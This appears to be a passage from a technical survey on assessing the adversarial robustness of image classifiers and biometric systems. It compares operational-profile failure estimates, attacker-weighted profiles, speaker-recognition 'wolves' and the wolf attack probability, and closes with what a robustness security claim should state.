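They tried a version that needs no labels on handwritten letters. One test repeated the classifier's errors many times, as a spammer would, and another mixed in capital letters that were absent from training. Most of the letters the method rejected were repeated errors or capitals, and it was accurate on the letters it accepted. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports less success with deep networks and small perturbations. Some adversarial images very similar to clean ones got through and caused many errors. The method also rejected every image in a set with harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness,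 although the classifier could label them correctly.

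## Assessment practice: weighting inputs by ordinary use and by attack

Certificates and run-time checks each cover one input at a time, but a regulator or customer approving a whole system needs a claim about all the inputs it will receive. Safety engineers usually make this claim by weighting each kind of input by how often it occurs in ordinary use. In biometrics, where systems have to withstand impostors, some researchers instead assume that the attacker submits the most effective input available.

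### Adding up failures by frequency of use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in service. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i. The weight wᵢ is the share of ordinary inputs that fall in the cell, and fᵢ is the share of random points in the cell that the classifier mislabels. The probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong is then

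λ = Σ wᵢfᵢ.

The weights form the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues estimate it by placing a small bell curve on each recorded input and adding up the curves, which requires no labels. Measuring fᵢ requires the correct label, so they make the cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same label. This is possible because pictures with different labels tend to be far apart compared with the perturbations robustness researchers study.

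If a cell contains a labelled example, that label applies to the whole cell. If it contains none, Zhao and colleagues use the label the classifier gives most often at random points in the cell. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets a failure rate of zero there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier has regions where it performs very badly.

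The assumption may explain a discrepancy in a test on artificial data, where each input is a point in a square. With sparse training data, the classifier mislabelled 8.0% of the test points, but the cell method estimated its failure rate at 0.8%. If the data follow the operational profile, as the method assumes, both numbers estimate the same failure rate. A region where the classifier is consistently wrong would raise the test error without raising the cell estimate, and an attacker could exploit such a region.

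For pictures, the number of cells would be astronomically large. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and divide this compressed space into cells. They then measure how often random changes to pictures from a cell cause an error. The table gives their results for two classifiers that were not trained to resist attacks.

| Test set | Ordinary test error | Failure rate, all cells weighted equally | Failure rate, cells weighted by use |
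|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

On MNIST, the classifier does better in the cells that ordinary digits fall into most often. An attacker who chose cells uniformly at random would raise the failure rate from 3.7% to 10.7%. On CIFAR-10, the same attack would make almost no difference because ordinary use is spread fairly evenly over the cells. An attacker who knew the weak cells might still raise the failure rate well above 23.8%, but the averages do not show how much failure rates differ between cells.

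These results cover only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, evaluating them takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues suggest evaluating enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of ordinary use. For the unevaluated cells, an assessor could assume either that the classifier always fails or that it fails as often as in the evaluated ones. The choice makes little difference in ordinary use, since the unevaluated cells can add at most one percentage point to the failure rate. But an attacker with a selection factor of 20 could raise the share of inputs from those cells to 20%, so only the first assumption is safe.

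### From a classifier to a whole machine

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, connect the classifier's failure rate to a safety claim about the machine that uses it. One of their cases is a simulated underwater robot that inspects objects such as pipes and gas tanks. The analysis starts with a list of what could go wrong. For example, the robot may misidentify an object, plan a bad route and come too close to it. A fault tree then records which combinations of component failures lead to that outcome. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the highest classifier failure rate at which the robot still meets its safety target.

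Dong and colleagues propose basing the target on how well human divers or remote operators do the same job, but they note a lack of data on this. They also recommend updating the operational profile as the system collects new data.

A fault tree can be badly wrong under attack, even if every number in it is right for ordinary use. Suppose the robot comes too close only when its classifier and a backup sonar both fail, and each fails on 1% of objects. If the failures are independent, both fail on one object in 10,000. An attacker who places an object that the classifier always mislabels raises this to one in 100. If the attacker also chose the object to confuse the sonar, the rate could be much higher.

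Neither paper models an attacker who chooses inputs, and their advice on testing reflects this. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) recommend looking for adversarial examples that are likely to occur in ordinary use, because fixing very rare ones does little for reliability. But an attacker can use a rare weak input just as well as a common one, and a developer who follows this advice is less likely to have fixed the rare one.

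### The same measurements under an attacker profile

Suppose a camera system receives only three kinds of scene, each treated as one cell, though real cells would be far smaller. The attacker has a selection factor of 20 but cannot tell inputs within a cell apart. They can raise the share of night scenes from 1% to 20% and use rainy scenes for the remaining 80%.

| Cell | Share in ordinary use | Share under attack | Failure rate for random changes | Uncertified at the claimed radius |
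|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Rain | 9% | 80% | 1% | 20% |
| Night | 1% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| **Weighted sum, ordinary use** | | | **0.38%** | **7%** |
| **Weighted sum, attacker profile** | | | **4.8%** | **30%** |

For ordinary use, the sum is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.38%. With the attacker's weights, it is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, almost 13 times as high. Calculating the second figure doesn't require measuring the cells again.

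If the attacker can also perturb the inputs, the failure rates need to change as well as the weights. The rate fᵢ measures how often random changes cause an error, but an attacker searches for a change that does. If one point in a million around a photograph causes an error, fᵢ is negligible, yet an attacker who finds that point succeeds every time. The last column therefore replaces fᵢ with the share of inputs that the system mislabels or cannot certify at the claimed radius. Under the attacker profile, this means the attacker succeeds at most 30% of the time.

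Dong and colleagues defend the use of random changes by arguing that some risk is acceptable in every practical application, so proving that no adversarial examples exist is neither necessary nor realistic. This is reasonable for sensor noise or small changes in lighting, because these are not chosen to cause classifier errors.

They also suggest that proofs could supply fᵢ. If a proof covers part of a cell, only the rest can fail. (Their text sets the failure rate to the part the proof covers, presumably by mistake.) For images, this helps only if the proof covers the whole cell. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a proof that covers 90% of the cell's width for each value covers 0.9³⁰⁷² of its volume, which is practically zero. Certificates are therefore better suited to a sum over actual inputs, as in the last column of the table, than to a sum over cell volumes.

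### Speakers who are easy to imitate

Biometric systems check whether a voice, fingerprint or face belongs to the claimed person. Developers usually report a false acceptance rate, the share of impostor attempts that succeed, averaged over impostors and users. This average has the same problem as an average over test images, because attackers can choose both the impostor and the user to imitate.

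In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) looked for such differences in a NIST evaluation of speaker recognition. They call speakers goats if the system often fails to recognise them, lambs if others can easily pass as them, and wolves if they can easily pass as others. Everyone else is a sheep. They point out that lambs are a weakness if an attacker can identify them, by trial and error or from some visible characteristic, and wolves are a weakness if an attacker can recruit them. An attacker can therefore choose the victim and the impostor separately.

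Doddington and colleagues analyzed one system using recordings of more than 200 women, including 399,462 trials in which the speaker was not the person claimed. The scores differed between speakers by far more than chance would explain, both for the speakers imitated and for their imitators. But the speakers did not fall into separate groups, and Doddington and colleagues think it more likely that they vary continuously. Certified radii also vary continuously rather than falling into separate groups.

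Doddington and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the false acceptance rate varied ninefold between random selections of speakers, with the threshold set so that the system missed genuine speakers equally often. A published average can therefore depend heavily on which speakers were tested. They report that the quarter of speakers hardest to recognise accounted for 75% of the misses. That figure probably rests on very few errors, because the data included only 535 genuine trials and the threshold was set for a miss rate of 1%.

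### The strongest input an impostor can submit

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, propose replacing one of the averages with a maximum. A biometric system compares each input with a stored record called a template. The false acceptance rate averages over inputs from all humans and over all templates:

FAR = average over inputs s of [average over templates t of P(s matches t)].

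The wolf attack probability keeps the average over templates but takes the maximum over inputs, including artificial ones:

WAP = maximum over inputs s of [average over templates t of P(s matches t)].

This is the success rate of an attacker who knows the matching algorithm but nothing about the victim's fingerprint or voice. It is never lower than the false acceptance rate and can be far higher.

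Une and colleagues calculate the chance that a deliberately chosen forgery would fool a simple fingerprint system. Each template records 40 points where a ridge ends or splits, each at one of 400 places and with one of four directions. The system accepts a fingerprint if at least 25 points match in both place and direction. Earlier researchers had estimated that a random forgery with 40 points would succeed with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. Une and colleagues consider a forgery with a point at all 400 places. Every point in the template then matches in place, and each has a one in four chance of matching in direction. The probability of at least 25 matches is about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If the system required only 10 matches, the forgery would succeed more than half the time.

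The earlier researchers had set such forgeries aside because a system could easily detect and reject a fingerprint with far too many points. Une and colleagues reply that an assessment of the matching algorithm should not assume extra safeguards. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different claims. A claim about the algorithm alone has to allow fingerprints with all 400 points, while a claim about the complete system can exclude such fingerprints if the system actually rejects them.

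Une and colleagues found an input that matched every template in a finger-vein matching system. The system labels each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counts a mismatch only where one image has vein and the other has background, so an image made entirely of ambiguous pixels never mismatches. They found this flaw only in the matching step, and note that they had no such input for the complete system, which first extracts the vein pattern from a photograph.

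The wolf attack probability did not replace the average. According to Une and colleagues, the industry in 2007 had an established measure, the false acceptance rate, only for impostors who make no special effort. Ten years later, researchers studying voice attacks still described it as the conventional measure of security.

### Where the comparison with certificates fails

Taking the maximum over inputs works in biometrics because the attacker still faces an unknown template. That maximum can be anything from one in two million to certainty, so it can distinguish between systems. An attacker who wants an image classifier to make any mistake faces one fixed network, so the corresponding maximum is 1 as soon as a single input can be exploited. Nearly every classifier in use has such an input. A more informative figure requires a limit on the attacker's choice, such as a selection factor or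 a number of candidates.

The two fields also differ in which inputs they include. Une and colleagues include forgeries that no human finger could produce, whereas an attacker who selects weakly certified inputs starts from natural ones. A closer counterpart would take the maximum only over samples from real people, such as Doddington and colleagues' wolves.

Une and colleagues could find their maximum by analysing a simple matching rule, but we have no such calculation for the set of all natural photographs. The wolf attack probability also measures how often impostors succeed, whereas certificates give only an upper limit on that rate.

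### What the robustness standard covers

One international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), deals specifically with proofs of robustness. It is the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The official ISO/IEC summary describes it as a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods, which are techniques for proving properties of a system mathematically. A retailer's overview of the standard lists solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as examples, but not randomized smoothing.

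According to the overview, a formal method can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Reporting these three outcomes separately would improve on certified accuracy alone, which does not distinguish inputs with a known counterexample from undecided ones.

Neither summary covers who chooses the inputs, how the radii are distributed, how the weakest group performs or what happens to inputs without a proof. A developer who cites the standard in a security claim should therefore state all four, and a customer should ask for them. Cullen and colleagues complain that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification methods, and worry that a company that believes its model is "certifiably robust" may see no reason to take other security measures.

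### What a security claim should state

The claim should name the type of perturbation and the radius, and list familiar changes it does not cover, such as rotating or shifting the whole image. It helps to express the radius in visible terms, such as how many brightness steps an attacker could change every pixel by.

A developer who claims robustness should also state who chooses the starting input and from what pool. A fixed photograph, the best of 20 photographs and any photograph on the internet call for different calculations. The dispute about fingerprints with 400 points shows that the pool has to be explicit even when both sides agree on the mathematics. If the developer assumes a limit on selection, they should explain why. They should also state whether they assume the attacker has a copy of the model.

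Readers can use the full distribution of radii to check the claim at the radius they need, which they cannot do with an average. For smoothed classifiers, the developer should also publish the noise level, the number of votes and the shares of votes for the correct label.

Results for the weakest group should include the number of test inputs and an interval that accounts for picking the worst of several groups. The groups should include any that an attacker can recognise, such as night photographs, as well as the classifier's own classes. When Dong and colleagues trained a ground robot's sign detector to resist attacks, its average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.80 over five types of sign. It fell from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs but barely changed for cross signs.

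The claim should cover what the system does with uncertified inputs. The system may answer anyway, abstain or pass them to a person, and an attack has different consequences in each case. If the system checks certificates at run time, the developer should report how many wrong labels pass the check and how many abstentions the fallback can handle.

Finally, a claim needs a date and a description of where the test inputs came from. Operational profiles change slowly in many applications, but attackers can change their inputs as soon as they learn which ones work. Records of past attacks are therefore a weak basis for an attacker profile.

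### Two claims from the same test

Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to sort customers' photographs of damaged cars into five kinds of damage. The developer tests it on 6,000 photographs drawn at random from last year's claims. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the classifier correctly labels and certifies 5,820 of them (97%). It does the same for 255 of the 300 hail damage photographs (85%). Each of the other four kinds has more than 300 photographs and a certified accuracy of at least 95%.

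The data do not support a claim by the developer that "a customer who alters a photograph has at most a 3% chance of fooling the classifier." About 15% of hail photographs are uncertified. If a customer with hail damage has a copy of the model and 20 photographs that are like independent draws from the hail photographs, the chance that at least one is uncertified is 96%. The claim also places no limit on the alteration, so it would cover rotating the picture or replacing it.

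The same data do support a more limited claim: "Suppose a customer has only one photograph of the damage, and it is typical of last year's photographs of that kind of damage. If the customer changes it by an ℓ2 distance of less than 0.5, the classifier has at most a 21% chance of returning a wrong label, whatever the kind of damage. We have 95% confidence in this limit. It does not apply to customers who can choose among several photographs." The 21% is rounded up from the upper limit for hail photographs, which is just over 20% when each of the five kinds of damage is allowed a fifth of the 5% error probability.

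If the system also checks every submitted photograph at radius 0.5 and sends the uncertified ones to a human assessor, the developer can add a claim that covers customers who choose which photograph to alter: "Whichever photograph the customer starts from, a change smaller than 0.5 cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one that the system accepts, except through a sampling error in the certificate." This claim does not cover unaltered photographs that the classifier gets wrong and certifies, but the developer can count these in the same 6,000.
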